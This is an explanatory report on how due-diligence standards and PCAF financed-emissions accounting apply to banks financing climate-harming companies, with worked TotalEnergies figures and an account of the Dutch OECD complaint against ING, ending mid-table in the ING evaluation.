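# Climate-change precedents for due diligence on diffuse global risk by banks and investors

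## What does due diligence ask of a bank, and why is a global risk hard for it?

Due diligence is the ongoing process by which a company identifies, prevents, reduces and reports on the harm it is involved in. Two international standards set out what the process should contain. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) cover human rights and apply to companies of every size. The OECD Guidelines are recommendations to multinational companies from the mostly rich member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and from other governments that have signed up. The guidelines cover human rights, labour, the environment, bribery and consumer protection, and have explicitly mentioned climate change since a 2023 revision.

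Neither standard legally binds companies. The OECD Guidelines do bind the governments that adhere to them, according to *OECD Guidelines*, an introduction by the campaign network OECD Watch. Each of those governments runs a national contact point, an office that takes complaints about companies. It can mediate and make recommendations but cannot compel a company to act.

Due diligence typically deals with harms like unsafe wiring in a factory or a mine that poisons a river, where the harm happens in one place, affects a known group of people, and involves a short chain of companies. Since 2017, campaign groups have tried to apply the same ideas to climate change, which is a diffuse global risk. Such a risk threatens people everywhere and has many contributors, and the harm to one victim can't be traced to one contributor. Advanced artificial intelligence can be compared to climate change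 because capital from many sources funds work whose worst outcomes would affect everyone. In the climate cases, courts and complaint bodies have already had to work out how far due diligence can cover this kind of risk.

### The steps

In *Due Diligence for Responsible Corporate Lending and Securities Underwriting* (2019), the OECD warned lenders that the term "due diligence" could cause confusion, because bankers already use it for a check before a deal, in which the bank looks for legal, financial and reputational risks to itself. Under the two standards, the bank looks for risks to other people and to the environment for as long as it has the client. The two sets of risks often overlap, but the OECD observed that many harms persist because nobody regards them as financially material, or because the cost comes too late to matter to a lender.

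In its official commentaries on the revised Guidelines, the OECD (2023) lists six measures. For a bank they come to roughly this:

1. Adopt a policy on responsible conduct and build it into the systems that govern lending.
2. Identify actual and possible harms, for instance by screening clients by sector and country and looking harder at the risky ones.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce those harms, for instance by writing conditions into the loan contract.
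4. Track whether the client has done what it promised, perhaps as part of the annual credit review.
5. Report publicly on how the bank is dealing with the harms.
6. Provide a remedy, or help to provide one, where the bank's own part in the harm calls for it.

The Guiding Principles have the same core (assess, act, track, communicate), with a policy commitment before it and remedy after it.

A large bank cannot study every client in depth, and neither standard requires it to. It may start with the harms that are most severe and most likely. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people or how much of the environment it affects, and whether anyone can undo it. The bank is not supposed to consider the client's commercial importance. Reporting is harder for a bank than for, say, a clothing retailer, because banks in most European countries owe their clients confidentiality, and in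 Switzerland and Singapore a breach can be a crime. The client can waive that protection, so a bank may ask for a waiver before it lends.

### Cause, contribute, directly linked

What a bank should do about a harm depends on how it is involved. Both standards recognise three degrees of involvement.

A bank *causes* a harm when its own conduct is enough to produce it. *OECD releases letters clarifying banks' human rights responsibilities*, by the bank-monitoring campaign group BankTrack, gives the example of discrimination against ethnic minorities in granting mortgages. The bank should stop the harmful conduct and repair the damage.

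A bank *contributes* to a harm when it acts alongside others to cause it, or when it makes causing the harm easier or more attractive for a client. In 2017 advice to BankTrack, the UN human rights office, OHCHR, gave the example of a bank that financed an infrastructure project with a clear risk of forcing people from their homes. The bank knew or should have known of the risk, but did nothing to get the client to prevent or reduce it. If people are then displaced, the bank may have contributed to the harm. If it did, it should end its contribution, press the client to reduce any remaining harm, and provide or help provide a remedy.

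Under the OECD Guidelines, a contribution to harm must be substantial, which excludes "minor or trivial" ones. The Guiding Principles contain no such threshold, but OHCHR thinks the practical result is much the same, because an act with only a trivial effect on the client does not make the harm more likely. To judge whether a bank has contributed, the OECD considers how far the bank raised the risk, whether it could have foreseen the harm, and what it did to make the harm less likely. Having a business as a client does not by itself count as contributing to the harm that business causes. Banks and campaigners have argued over whether ordinary finance can count as contribution at all. *Steps forward and steps back on the road to access to remedy* connects this dispute with a January 2017 paper by the Thun Group of banks.

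A harm is *directly linked* to a bank when a loan connects the bank to the client's harmful conduct, but the bank has neither caused nor contributed to the harm. For example, a bank may be one of several lenders to a project, and the client may break safety rules it had agreed to follow, putting its workers' health at risk. Once the bank learns of this, it should use whatever influence it has over the client, but it does not have to pay for a remedy. The OECD expects most harm done by a bank's clients to fall in this category.

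In OHCHR's view, a bank that learns of a continuing abuse by its client and takes no reasonable steps over time may move from being directly linked to the abuse to contributing to it, because its inaction helps the abuse continue. A bank that imposes real safeguards moves in the opposite direction.

The standards define *leverage* as the ability to change the conduct of the company that does the harm. A bank has most of its leverage before it pays out the money, when it can still make the loan conditional on an independent assessment or tie the interest rate to the client's performance. Afterwards it usually cannot stop payments or demand early repayment unless the contract allows it, and its main remaining threat is to refuse the next loan. Having little leverage does not change whether a bank is involved in the harm, but the bank should try to build more, for instance by acting with the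 other lenders. Ending the relationship is generally a last resort, although the OECD accepts that it may be the first response where the harm is very severe.

### Scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions

Assessing a company's involvement in climate change begins with counting its greenhouse gas emissions. The usual method is the GHG Protocol, an accounting standard that a business alliance and an American non-profit launched in 1998. It sorts emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 covers direct emissions from sources that the company owns or controls, such as its boilers and vehicles. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the energy it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in its value chain, from the goods it purchases to the use of the products it sells.

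Scope 3 matters a great deal for an oil company because it includes the emissions from customers burning its fuel. For a bank, Scope 3 includes the emissions of the companies it finances. The share of a client's emissions that a lender should count depends on an attribution factor, which compares the loan with the client's value. Companies that follow the Protocol's corporate standard must report Scopes 1 and 2 but have discretion over Scope 3. The OECD's 2023 commentaries go further by calling for emissions targets that take Scope 3 into account as far as the available information allows.

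The same tonne of greenhouse gas can be counted in several companies' emissions accounts. When a haulage firm burns diesel, the emissions are Scope 1 for the haulier and Scope 3 for the oil company, and they may also be counted in the Scope 3 emissions of the oil company's bank. This overlap is useful for showing everyone who might influence a given emission, but much less useful for deciding who is responsible for it.

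### Four difficulties

In a footnote to the test for contribution in its 2019 guidance, the OECD wrote that for harms that are "collective, diffuse and transboundary in nature such as climate change", the relationship between the finance and the client's conduct may need "a more nuanced analysis", but it did not elaborate. Climate change ranks high on two measures of severity, reach and irreversibility, so a bank that sets priorities honestly could hardly put it last. The analysis is hard because of four other features.

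The first difficulty is that a global risk has no identifiable victim. Under the Guiding Principles, a company should work out its "specific impacts on specific people" in the particular setting where it operates. A bank that lends for a dam can find the villages in the valley, ask the people there what they fear, and check later whether the builder has compensated them, but a bank that lends to an oil company cannot connect a particular cargo with a particular flood. TotalEnergies, the French oil and gas company, stressed this difficulty in the suit that the Paris Court of Justice (2026) decided. It argued that French legislators wrote the law at issue in response to the 2013 collapse of Rana Plaza, a building full of garment workshops in Bangladesh, and had specific risks of that sort in mind. The objection is weaker against the OECD Guidelines, under which serious damage to an ecosystem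 counts as a harm whether or not anyone can name a person who suffered. The Guiding Principles also let a company consult independent experts where it cannot consult those affected, but providing remedy is harder because someone has to receive it.

Each contributor's share is also small. No single company's emissions are enough to change the climate, so no company *causes* the harm in the sense of the standards, and if contribution must be substantial, nearly every emitter can call its own part minor. A lender can make that argument more strongly because it is further removed from the emissions. The OECD partly addressed this problem in 2023. Its commentaries now refer to a company's "share of cumulative impacts", and a company contributes to environmental harm if its activities cause that harm in combination with those of others. Where nobody can measure the contribution, the assessment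 considers whether the company's conduct matches recognised standards, regulations and international agreements. This is a considerable change, because the assessment can then proceed without establishing how much damage one company did. The International Court of Justice went further for states in an advisory opinion of July 2025. It rejected the "drop in the ocean" defence, as the law firm Loyens & Loeff notes in its *ESG litigation trend report*, but the opinion is not binding and concerns the obligations of governments.

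Another difficulty is that the activity is lawful. The standards define leverage as the ability to change "wrongful practices". A client that breaks safety rules can correct this and stay in business, but an oil company that sells oil is doing what its licences permit, and the emissions come from the product itself. TotalEnergies told the Paris court that no enforceable obligation required it to cut its emissions on the scale the claimants wanted, and that the 2015 Paris climate agreement binds states, not private companies. Under the Guiding Principles, however, the responsibility to respect human rights goes beyond compliance with national law, and the OECD now expects companies to keep their emissions consistent with internationally agreed temperature goals. These standards are recommendations, so a claimant who wants a court order has to base the claim on binding law.

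The remaining difficulty is that competitors can replace the bank or its client. If one bank refuses a loan, another may make it (refinancing), and if one producer sells less oil, another may sell more (substitution). The OECD acknowledges that competition among lenders weakens a bank's leverage over a client, especially when the client can easily get similar terms elsewhere. Refinancing can defeat a bank's efforts on local and global harms alike, but substitution weakens the case for acting on a global harm more than on a local one. If a mining company abandons a pit that would have displaced a village, that village is safe even if a competitor digs elsewhere, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted. The OECD recommends that banks pool their leverage, within the limits of competition law, and press governments for rules that apply to all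 banks, though how well this works depends on how many lenders join.

### The proceedings

The claimants in these proceedings used three legal routes. The first is a complaint to a national contact point under the OECD Guidelines. The second is a Dutch court claim based on the duty of care, an unwritten standard of proper conduct in tort law, the law of civil wrongs. The third is a French court claim based on the duty of vigilance, which some English translations also call a duty of care. A 2017 law created this duty by requiring large companies to publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm. The claimants against TotalEnergies argued that the vigilance law derives from the voluntary UN and OECD standards, and that a judge should use international standards to decide what a prudent company would do.

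Several of the cases are unfinished. The Shell case was still before the Dutch Supreme Court in October 2026, according to Donovan's *Big Oil on Trial* (2026), published on a website critical of Shell. A Dutch court has allowed the claim against the bank ING to proceed, according to *De eerste overwinning in onze Klimaatzaak tegen ING!* (2026), a notice from Milieudefensie, the environmental group that brought both suits.

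| Defendant | Forum | Legal basis | Stage reached | Binding on the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ING | Dutch national contact point | OECD Guidelines | Final statement, 2019 | No |
| Shell | Dutch courts | Duty of care | Judgments in 2021 and 2024; Supreme Court appeal pending in October 2026 | Yes, subject to appeal |
| ING | Dutch district court | Duty of care | Claim admitted, 2026 | Yes, once the court rules on the claim |
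| TotalEnergies | Paris Court of Justice | Duty of vigilance; also the Civil Code's rules on ecological damage | First-instance judgment, 25 June 2026 | Yes |
| BNP Paribas | Paris Court of Justice | Duty of vigilance | Suits filed in 2023 | Yes, if the court makes an order |

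## How is a financier's share of global emissions calculated?

A large company may have dozens of lenders and many thousands of shareholders, so a bank counting its clients' emissions has to decide how much of each client's total to count as its own. The standard rule divides a company's emissions among its financiers in proportion to the money each has in it. Accountants call a financier's share its *financed emissions*. These are by far the largest item in most banks' and investors' emissions accounts.

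### The PCAF standard

In 2015 fourteen Dutch financial institutions founded the Partnership for Carbon Accounting Financials (PCAF) to agree on a single method. Each had been using its own, which made the results hard to compare. ASN Bank led the group, which PCAF dates to a pledge made around that year's Paris climate summit. The method reached North America in 2018 and the rest of the world in 2019. *Partnership for Carbon Accounting Financials*, an early introduction by the Dutch central bank (DNB), counted 65 members with $4.5 trillion in assets. By 2025 PCAF had 719 members in over 85 countries, with nearly $100 trillion in assets.

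The current rules for loans and investments are in PCAF's *The Global GHG Accounting and Reporting Standard Part A* (third edition, December 2025). They cover ten kinds of finance, including company loans and shares, mortgages, car loans and government debt. PCAF membership is voluntary, and the industry writes its own rules. The team in charge of the latest revision included staff of HSBC, Morgan Stanley and ING. The GHG Protocol reviewed the first edition, from 2020, and found that it conformed to the Protocol's Scope 3 standard. The Protocol has since closed its review service, so it has not checked the later additions.

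Members must publish their financed emissions at least once a year. They may begin with part of their business, such as one sector or one type of loan, but must state how much of the total they covered and justify what they left out.

### The formula

For each client, the bank multiplies the client's annual emissions by an attribution factor, then adds up the results:

financed emissions = sum over all clients of (amount outstanding ÷ value of the client) × client's emissions

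For a loan, the amount outstanding is what the client still owes on a fixed date, usually the last day of the bank's financial year. The bank's share of the client's emissions therefore shrinks as the client repays. For listed shares, the amount outstanding is the market value of the bank's or investor's holding.

How a client is valued depends on whether its shares trade on a stock exchange. An unlisted company's value is the total equity plus total debt on its balance sheet. For a listed company, PCAF uses *enterprise value including cash* (EVIC), which is the market value of all the shares plus the book value of the debt and of any minority interests. The usual definition of enterprise value subtracts the company's cash, and PCAF gives an example to show why EVIC does not. Suppose a company has equity of 50, debt of 50 and cash of 20. If the cash is subtracted, the company is worth 80,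 so the shareholders and the lenders would each count 50/80, or 62.5%, of its emissions, for a total of 125%. If the cash is left in, each group counts half and the total is 100%.

By convention, this rule assigns the same emissions to a euro of debt as to a euro of equity. Shareholders can vote on who runs the company and lenders generally can't, but PCAF treats debt and equity as equally important because both fund the business.

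Some cases need special treatment. If accumulated losses push a company's equity below zero, as often happens with start-ups, the bank sets equity to zero and attributes all the emissions to the lenders. Governments have no equity to measure, so PCAF divides the amount lent by the size of the country's economy instead, though it acknowledges that this compares a debt with a yearly flow of income. When a client borrows for a self-contained project with its own budget, the bank counts only the project's emissions. A loan for an oil company's wind farm therefore counts as a loan to a wind farm, even if it frees the company's other money for drilling.

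### A worked example

TotalEnergies reported about 34 million tonnes (Mt) of Scope 1 and 2 emissions for 2024 and 342 Mt of Scope 3 emissions, which come mostly from customers burning its fuel. If the company is worth €150 billion and a bank has lent it €1 billion, the attribution factor is 1 ÷ 150, or 0.67%. The bank's share of the emissions is 0.23 Mt if it counts only Scopes 1 and 2, and about 2.5 Mt if it adds Scope 3.

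The table shows how these figures change with the company's value or the size of the loan. TotalEnergies' own emissions are the same in every row.

| | Loan | Company value | Attribution factor | Scopes 1 and 2 | Scopes 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | €1bn | €150bn | 0.67% | 0.23 Mt | 2.5 Mt |
| Value rises by a quarter | €1bn | €187.5bn | 0.53% | 0.18 Mt | 2.0 Mt |
| Value rises by a quarter, loan by a fifth | €1.2bn | €187.5bn | 0.64% | 0.22 Mt | 2.4 Mt |
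| Value falls by a quarter | €1bn | €112.5bn | 0.89% | 0.30 Mt | 3.3 Mt |

The choice of scopes has the largest effect on the bank's share, which becomes eleven times larger when Scope 3 is added. PCAF required its members to count the Scope 3 emissions of oil, gas and mining clients in reports published from 2021, those of transport, construction and industry from 2023, and those of every sector from 2025. Members report Scope 3 separately from Scopes 1 and 2. The parties in the Paris suit against TotalEnergies also disagreed about which scopes to include. According to the Paris Court of Justice, the company's vigilance plan for 2018 identified its Scope 1 and 2 emissions as a climate risk, and the claimants objected that the plan left out emissions from the use of the company's products.

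The other rows show problems with using the figure to measure progress. When the company's value rises by a quarter, the bank's share falls by half a million tonnes, although the company's emissions haven't changed. In the third row, the bank has also lent the oil company a fifth more, yet its financed emissions are still 4% lower than at the start. After a stock-market fall, a bank that had not changed its lending would have to report a rise of a third.

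PCAF illustrates this problem with an imaginary portfolio of four companies. When their share prices rise by 20% while their debts and emissions stay the same, the portfolio's emissions per million dollars invested fall from 100 tonnes to 90. PCAF recommends that asset owners and managers who use this measure correct it for the change in company values. In the example, the corrected figure is 100.9 tonnes, which is about 1% too high. PCAF requires anyone who publishes a corrected figure to publish the uncorrected one as well.

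The 2025 edition also recommends a "fluctuation analysis", in which a bank splits the change in its financed emissions into the parts due to changes in its lending, in company values and in clients' emissions. This is probably the most useful addition for an outsider, because it shows how much of the change came from clients emitting more or less. Banks are not required to do the analysis, and those that do may choose their own method.

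### Data quality

The formula also needs the client's emissions, and many companies don't publish them. PCAF lets banks fill the gaps with estimates, and has them grade each figure from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). For company loans, shares and bonds the grades are roughly these:

| Score | What the bank relies on |
|---|---|
| 1 | Emissions reported by the client and verified by an outside auditor |
| 2 | Reported emissions without verification, or an estimate from the client's energy use |
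| 3 | An estimate from the client's physical output, such as tonnes of steel |
| 4 | The client's revenue, multiplied by average emissions per euro of revenue in its sector |
| 5 | The size of the loan, with sector averages for everything else |

The lower grades have other problems besides imprecision. At scores 4 and 5 the bank applies a sector average, so a steelmaker that halves its emissions per tonne looks no better than its competitors, and the bank gets no credit for choosing it. Estimates based on revenue also change with prices. If a client's prices rise by 30% and its output stays the same, its estimated emissions rise by 30%. PCAF prefers estimates based on physical output for this reason, and the 2025 edition lets banks adjust the sector averages for inflation.

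Reported emissions figures can be inconsistent and out of date. PCAF advises members to buy all their data on shares and bonds from one provider, because providers differ even on Scopes 1 and 2. It says the coverage and reliability of Scope 3 data vary greatly between sectors and sources. Companies often publish their emissions later than their accounts, so a bank may have to combine one year's loan balances with the previous year's emissions.

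Banks should publish an average score for their portfolio, weighted by the size of each loan. PCAF gives the example of a lender with two oil and gas clients, a large one with a score of 3 and a smaller one with a score of 5, for an average of 3.5. Readers can learn from this average how well the bank knows its loan book, but much less about how far to trust its emissions total. A bank with large, well-documented loans to software companies and a small, badly documented loan to a coal mine would have a good average score, even though most of its financed emissions could be guesswork.

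PCAF argues for publishing the estimates anyway, because even rough ones show where a portfolio's emissions are concentrated. They seem good enough for a bank deciding which clients to look at first, which is also the second step of due diligence. They are less reliable for checking whether the bank has met a reduction target of, say, 5% a year, because a change in data source could move the total by more than that.

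### Finance that leaves no loan on the books

When a company issues bonds or shares, banks usually arrange the sale and investors provide the money. A bank may have none of these bonds or shares on its balance sheet at the end of the year, so the formula above would give it no share of the emissions. PCAF's *Facilitated Emissions* (2023) sets out a separate calculation for arranging such sales. Each bank divides the amount it arranged by the value of the company, multiplies by the company's annual emissions, and counts 33% of the result, only in the year of the deal.

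Suppose that a bank, acting alone, arranges a ten-year, €1 billion bond for TotalEnergies, with the same figures as before. The bank reports 0.83 Mt in the year the bond is issued and nothing afterwards. If it had instead lent the €1 billion for ten years, with repayment at the end, it would report 2.5 Mt every year, or 25 Mt in all. That is thirty times as much as for the bond, though TotalEnergies receives the same amount of money for the same period. The investors who buy the bond report the emissions attributed to it in full for as long as they hold it.

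There are good reasons to treat the two differently. As the accountancy institute ICAEW points out, the arranging bank normally puts in no money of its own and is involved only briefly. The choice of 33% is harder to explain. PCAF based it on a framework of the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, which rates the systemic importance of different banking activities. That framework concerns the damage a bank's failure would do to the financial system, and has no obvious connection to how much a bond sale contributes to emissions. According to Business Recorder's *Banks get carbon emissions standard they sought for stock, bond deals*, PCAF's executive director said that finding the number was complex and that the main aim was a method all banks could use, so the 33% seems to be more a compromise than a measurement.

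The choice of weight matters because so much fossil-fuel finance is underwritten. The American environmental group Sierra Club estimated that underwriting made up two thirds of US banks' financing for fossil-fuel expansion, as Business Recorder noted. A bank with that mix that counted underwriting at 33% would report only about 55% of the emissions it would report at full weight, even before considering that loans count every year and bond sales only once. PCAF added an option to publish the unweighted figure as well, after what Sierra Club (2023) called months of contentious debate.

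Financed emissions also leave out undrawn credit lines. If a bank has promised an oil company €5 billion and the company hasn't borrowed any of it by the end of the year, the promise adds nothing to the bank's figure. The 2025 edition of the PCAF standard has an optional method for counting undrawn credit, which banks report separately. PCAF also requires members to disclose large changes close to the reporting date, since a bank could otherwise lower its figure by having clients repay in December and borrow again in January.

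### Double counting

If all the lenders and shareholders of one company apply the formula correctly, their shares of its emissions add up to 100%, but the same emissions can be counted more than once across companies. Suppose that a power station emits 100 tonnes and sells all its electricity to one factory. The emissions are Scope 1 for the power station and Scope 2 for the factory. A bank that provides a tenth of the funding of each will report 10 tonnes for each, or 20 tonnes in total, although a tenth of the power station's emissions is only 10 tonnes. PCAF requires banks to report Scope 3 separately so that readers can see some of the double counting, but this would not reveal the double counting in this example, because banks may publish Scopes 1 and 2 as one number.

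Scope 3 adds many more layers of overlap. Loans between banks create one, because a bank's financed emissions become part of the Scope 3 emissions of any bank that lends to it. Where two banks have lent to each other, PCAF allows each to ignore the other's loan to it, since the calculation would otherwise be circular.

The GHG Protocol accepts double counting in Scope 3 when a company reports its own emissions or tracks its own target, because several companies can act on the same emission at once. It warns against adding different companies' Scope 3 figures to get a total for a region, and against two companies claiming credit for the same reduction.

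That defence does not apply if a court uses financiers' reported shares to split the cost of climate damage among them, because the shares would add up to far more than the total cost. The court could avoid most of the overlap by counting only Scope 1 emissions, but then an oil company's financiers would be held responsible for emissions from its rigs and refineries and not for those from the fuel it sells.

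### Absolute and intensity targets

An absolute target limits total emissions, while an intensity target limits emissions per unit, such as a megawatt-hour of electricity, a tonne of steel or a million euros lent. A company can meet an intensity target while its total emissions stay the same or rise.

TotalEnergies has both an absolute target and an intensity target for 2030 (*More Energy, Less Emissions*, 2026). It aims to cut Scope 1 and 2 emissions from the sites it operates, after deducting offsets, by 40% from 2015. It also aims to reduce the "life cycle carbon intensity" of the energy it sells, which accounts for nearly all of its emissions, by 25%. This intensity is the emissions from producing and using its energy products, minus the carbon it stores for others or in nature projects, divided by the amount of energy sold, including electricity.

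A company can lower its emissions intensity in two ways. If it sells 100 units of oil that emit 100 tonnes, its intensity is 1. It can reach 0.75 by replacing some of the oil with cleaner products, or by selling the same amount of oil and adding 33 units of carbon-free electricity. The second way cuts its intensity by 25% without reducing its emissions. ESG News' *TotalEnergies Cuts Methane Emissions 65%, Exceeds 2025 Climate Targets* (2026) reports that TotalEnergies' intensity had fallen by 18.6% by 2025, helped by the growth of its electricity business. Its Scope 1 and 2 emissions fell from 46 Mt in 2015 to 33.1 Mt, or 28%. In the Paris suit, the claimants' fallback request was for targets "expressed in absolute terms" that covered all three scopes.

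Intensity does have legitimate uses. PCAF advises against ranking banks by absolute financed emissions, because a large bank will have more than a small one whatever it lends to. Emissions per megawatt-hour or per tonne of steel show which of two clients is cleaner, and they don't change with the stock market. An absolute target can also discourage useful lending, since a bank that finances a steelmaker's switch away from coal adds emissions from the steelmaker to its own total before the new plant reduces them. PCAF lets banks report such "transition finance" separately, using criteria they choose. Warming depends on total emissions, though, so estimating an intensity target's effect on the climate requires an assumption about how much the company will produce.

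### Portfolio alignment

Financed emissions cover the past year. To judge whether a portfolio fits a temperature limit, a bank also needs to know what its clients plan to do and what that limit would require of them. The best-known tool for this is the Paris Agreement Capital Transition Assessment (PACTA), which the think tank 2° Investing Initiative developed and the American non-profit RMI later took over. ING, the defendant in two of the cases, helped adapt it to bank lending.

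PACTA compares companies' planned physical output with a reduction pathway, a modelled schedule of emissions or fuel use that would keep warming within a limit. It matches the companies in a portfolio to data on their power plants, mines, oil fields and factories, and adds up what they plan to produce over the next five years. For example, if oil production falls by 10% over five years in the pathway and a bank's clients plan to raise theirs by 5%, their planned output exceeds the pathway by 15% of today's output. This gap is measured in physical output, so a rise in the clients' share prices doesn't change it.

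The method covers only a few sectors with high emissions, such as power, fossil fuels, cars, steel and cement, and it depends on companies carrying out their plans. The choice of pathway also affects the result. The claimants against TotalEnergies asked the Paris Court of Justice for a 37% cut in oil by 2030 from the 2010 level, based on a pathway from the UN's climate science panel, or alternatively a 21% cut from the 2022 level, based on an International Energy Agency pathway. The agency presents its pathways as illustrations, not forecasts, and they describe the global energy system. Applying one to a single company requires a further assumption, usually that every company in the sector should change at the same rate.

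### Exposure, effect and blame

The attribution formula measures how much of a company's funding comes from one financier, and expresses this in tonnes. It is a good measure of exposure, because a bank with high financed emissions would have more clients in financial trouble if governments taxed carbon heavily. PCAF lists managing this kind of risk among the main uses of its standard.

A financier's calculated share of emissions doesn't measure what its finance causes. PCAF blurs this by saying that the purpose of following the money is to account for "emissions caused by" a bank's loans and investments. Measuring what a loan causes would require comparing the client's emissions with what they would have been without the loan, which the formula doesn't do. If the bank in the example sells its TotalEnergies loan to a competitor, 2.5 Mt of financed emissions move from the bank to the competitor,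 and the oil company carries on as before. The same is true when one investor buys existing shares from another, since the company receives no money from the trade. Refusing a new loan might reduce emissions by anything from nothing to more than the bank's calculated share, depending on whether another lender steps in and what the client would have built.

The formula also does not measure blame, and it uses none of the factors in the OECD's test for contribution. Two banks that have each lent €1 billion to the same oil company have the same financed emissions, even if one attached strict conditions to its loan and the other asked no questions.

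## What did the Dutch OECD contact point ask of ING?

The first climate complaint that a national contact point accepted concerned ING, a Dutch bank with 57,000 employees in 40 countries. Four campaign groups (Oxfam Novib, Greenpeace Netherlands, BankTrack and Milieudefensie) filed it on 8 May 2017. The Dutch contact point accepted the case that November, mediated, and closed it on 19 April 2019 with a seven-page final statement, *NCP Eindverklaring melding NGO's versus ING* (2019). In November 2020 it published an evaluation of what had happened since.

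The contact point was more cautious in its wording than campaigners, who often cite this as the case in which a contact point told a bank to bring its lending into line with the Paris Agreement. Some of the best-known results were promises by ING or agreements between the parties.

### The complaint

ING reported the emissions of its own offices and had advertised itself as "climate neutral since 2007". The groups' *Complaint against ING for violation of the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises*, published by Oxfam Novib, objected that this ignored the much larger emissions of the companies ING financed. It cited research showing that 89% of ING's loans and underwriting for energy companies between 2009 and 2014 had gone to fossil fuels, about $24.5 billion against $2.9 billion for sustainable energy. ING had stopped financing new coal mines and coal-fired power stations in November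 2015, except for projects already under discussion. It still planned to finance four unbuilt coal plants, including one in Indonesia from which two French banks had withdrawn.

The groups wanted ING to promise publicly by 1 September 2017 that, in 2018 at the latest, it would publish its total carbon footprint, including financed emissions, and set targets to bring those emissions into line with a 1.5°C limit on warming.

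They relied on three chapters of the OECD Guidelines:

- **Disclosure (chapter III)** encourages companies to report on their policies and performance. The commentary mentions both direct and indirect greenhouse gas emissions.
- **Environment (chapter VI)** calls for a management system with measurable objectives and, where appropriate, targets. It also tells companies not to use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious damage.
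- **Consumer interests (chapter VIII)** forbids misleading claims, which the groups applied to "climate neutral".

The 2011 edition, then in force, did not mention climate change by name, so the groups had to rely on broader provisions. They did not invoke the chapter on general policies, which contains the rules on due diligence and on causing, contributing to or being directly linked to harm. Leaving it out made their task easier, because they only had to show that ING was failing to measure and manage its emissions, not that its loans had contributed to any particular damage. It also made the case unlikely to settle how a bank is involved in climate change.

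### ING's answer

According to OECD Watch, ING called the complaint impracticable, unnecessary and unfounded. Its main argument was that the indirect emissions of its loan book could not be measured. Arnaud Cohen Stuart, the bank's head of business ethics, later told Alfsen that there was neither a method nor data for doing so. "No one could do it," he said in *Groundbreaking climate change complaint*, Alfsen's article for the Norwegian contact point's annual report.

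This was a fair description of the state of the art in 2017. PCAF had not yet finished its method, and ING followed the work as a member of its sounding board. ING had also been working on a method with outside partners since 2015. The complainants pointed out that two Dutch pension funds had already set targets, one of them to cut the emissions of the companies in its share portfolio by 25% by 2020. The comparison was only partly apt, because a bank lends to many unlisted companies that publish little about their emissions.

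In its initial assessment of 14 November 2017, the contact point acknowledged that calculating emissions was complex but took the case anyway. It thought the parties could still discuss the matter, and that the case might clarify what due diligence on climate change meant for the financial sector. In its final statement, it accepted that financed emissions are indirect and therefore harder to measure and control, but stressed that companies should measure and disclose even in the "absence of a methodology or international accepted standard", a passage quoted in the Australian National Contact Point's *Final Statement* (2021) on a later complaint.

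### From the Guidelines to the Paris Agreement

Since the Paris Agreement binds only states, the contact point connected it to ING through the environment chapter of the Guidelines. Under that chapter, a company's environmental targets should, where appropriate, be consistent with "relevant national policies and international environmental commitments". The contact point considered the Paris Agreement the most relevant international agreement on climate change and noted that the Netherlands had signed it. A bank that follows the Guidelines should therefore take the agreement into account when it sets targets.

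From this the contact point concluded that the Guidelines "demand" that every commercial bank, including ING, "put effort into defining, where appropriate, concrete targets" that move its impact "towards alignment" with those policies and commitments. The contact point quoted this conclusion in its *Evaluation of the NCP Final Statement dated 19 April 2019* (2020) and repeated most of it at the end.

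The wording is less demanding than it first seems. It requires effort, which a bank can make without setting a target. "Where appropriate" lets a bank argue that a target would make no sense for some part of its business, or that it is too early to set one. The contact point took that phrase from the Guidelines, so it could hardly have left it out. "Towards alignment" gives a direction but no speed or deadline.

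Two accounts of the result omit the qualification. BankTrack announced it in *Dutch NCP on OECD Guidelines*, under a headline stating that banks "must publish climate targets in line with Paris Climate Agreement". The Climate Litigation Database's *BankTrack, et al. vs. ING Bank* describes ING as "obliged" to set such goals. BankTrack did acknowledge that the contact point had not established whether ING was in breach of the Guidelines in 2017.

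### What the parties agreed, and what they did not

Most of the specific commitments came from ING or from the mediation. The parties welcomed Terra, ING's new approach to measuring and steering the climate impact of its lending. The agreed points also included ING's commitment to cut its thermal coal exposure to nearly zero by 2025 and to finance no new coal-fired power stations. The two sides also agreed to jointly call on the Dutch government to ask the International Energy Agency for two scenarios with a 66% chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C, one with carbon capture and storage and one without.

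ING had announced the coal commitment in December 2017, a month after the contact point accepted the case, and Terra in September 2018, during the mediation. The timing suggests that the complaint put some pressure on the bank. But ING had adopted its first coal policy and begun work on a method in 2015, so it might have taken similar steps without a complaint, perhaps later.

The parties still disagreed about the temperature limit. ING had committed to the Paris goal of keeping warming "well below" 2°C, while the groups wanted 1.5°C. The groups also wanted intermediate targets, for years such as 2020, 2025 and 2030, to track ING's progress. ING said it fully intended to set some but that Terra was not far enough along. Here the contact point only "encourages" ING, a softer word than the "demand" it used for targets in general.

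The largest disagreement was over oil and gas. BankTrack's director, Johan Frijns, said ING's approach offered no solution for that industry. He wanted the bank to phase out oil and gas finance completely, as it was doing with coal. He put ING's oil and gas finance at $25.5 billion between 2015 and 2018.

### How Terra works

Terra treats each carbon-intensive sector separately:

1. ING selects the sectors in its loan book that matter most for the climate. It chose nine: power, fossil fuels, cars, shipping, aviation, steel, cement, commercial property and homes.
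2. Within each sector, it looks at the part of the value chain that produces most of the climate impact. For oil and gas, this is production.
3. It measures the clients in that part of the chain, mostly with the alignment tool PACTA. For mortgages it uses PCAF's method, with a home's energy label as a stand-in for its actual energy use.
4. It compares the result with a pathway for that sector.
5. It sets a target, tries to steer its lending towards it, and reports on progress.

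The method gives a result for each sector but no total for the bank, although the complainants' first request was for a total footprint. It also leaves out commodity traders, who buy and sell oil without producing it. ING defended this by arguing that emissions depend on how much fuel companies produce, and that trade only changes who owns it. Leaving out traders is sensible when counting emissions, since including them would count the same oil again, but it is less convincing as a limit on due diligence, because traders are also clients and a loan to one may help a producer sell its oil.

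### What the evaluation found

The parties met with the contact point in June 2020 to review progress. The table shows the position at that time.

| Subject | Done | Not done |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | First Terra report published in September 2019, seven months early, with five of the nine sectors | Results for fossil fuels, steel, shipping and aviation |
| Mortgages | Dutch and German loans measured, €177 billion or 60% of the mortgage book | Other countries |
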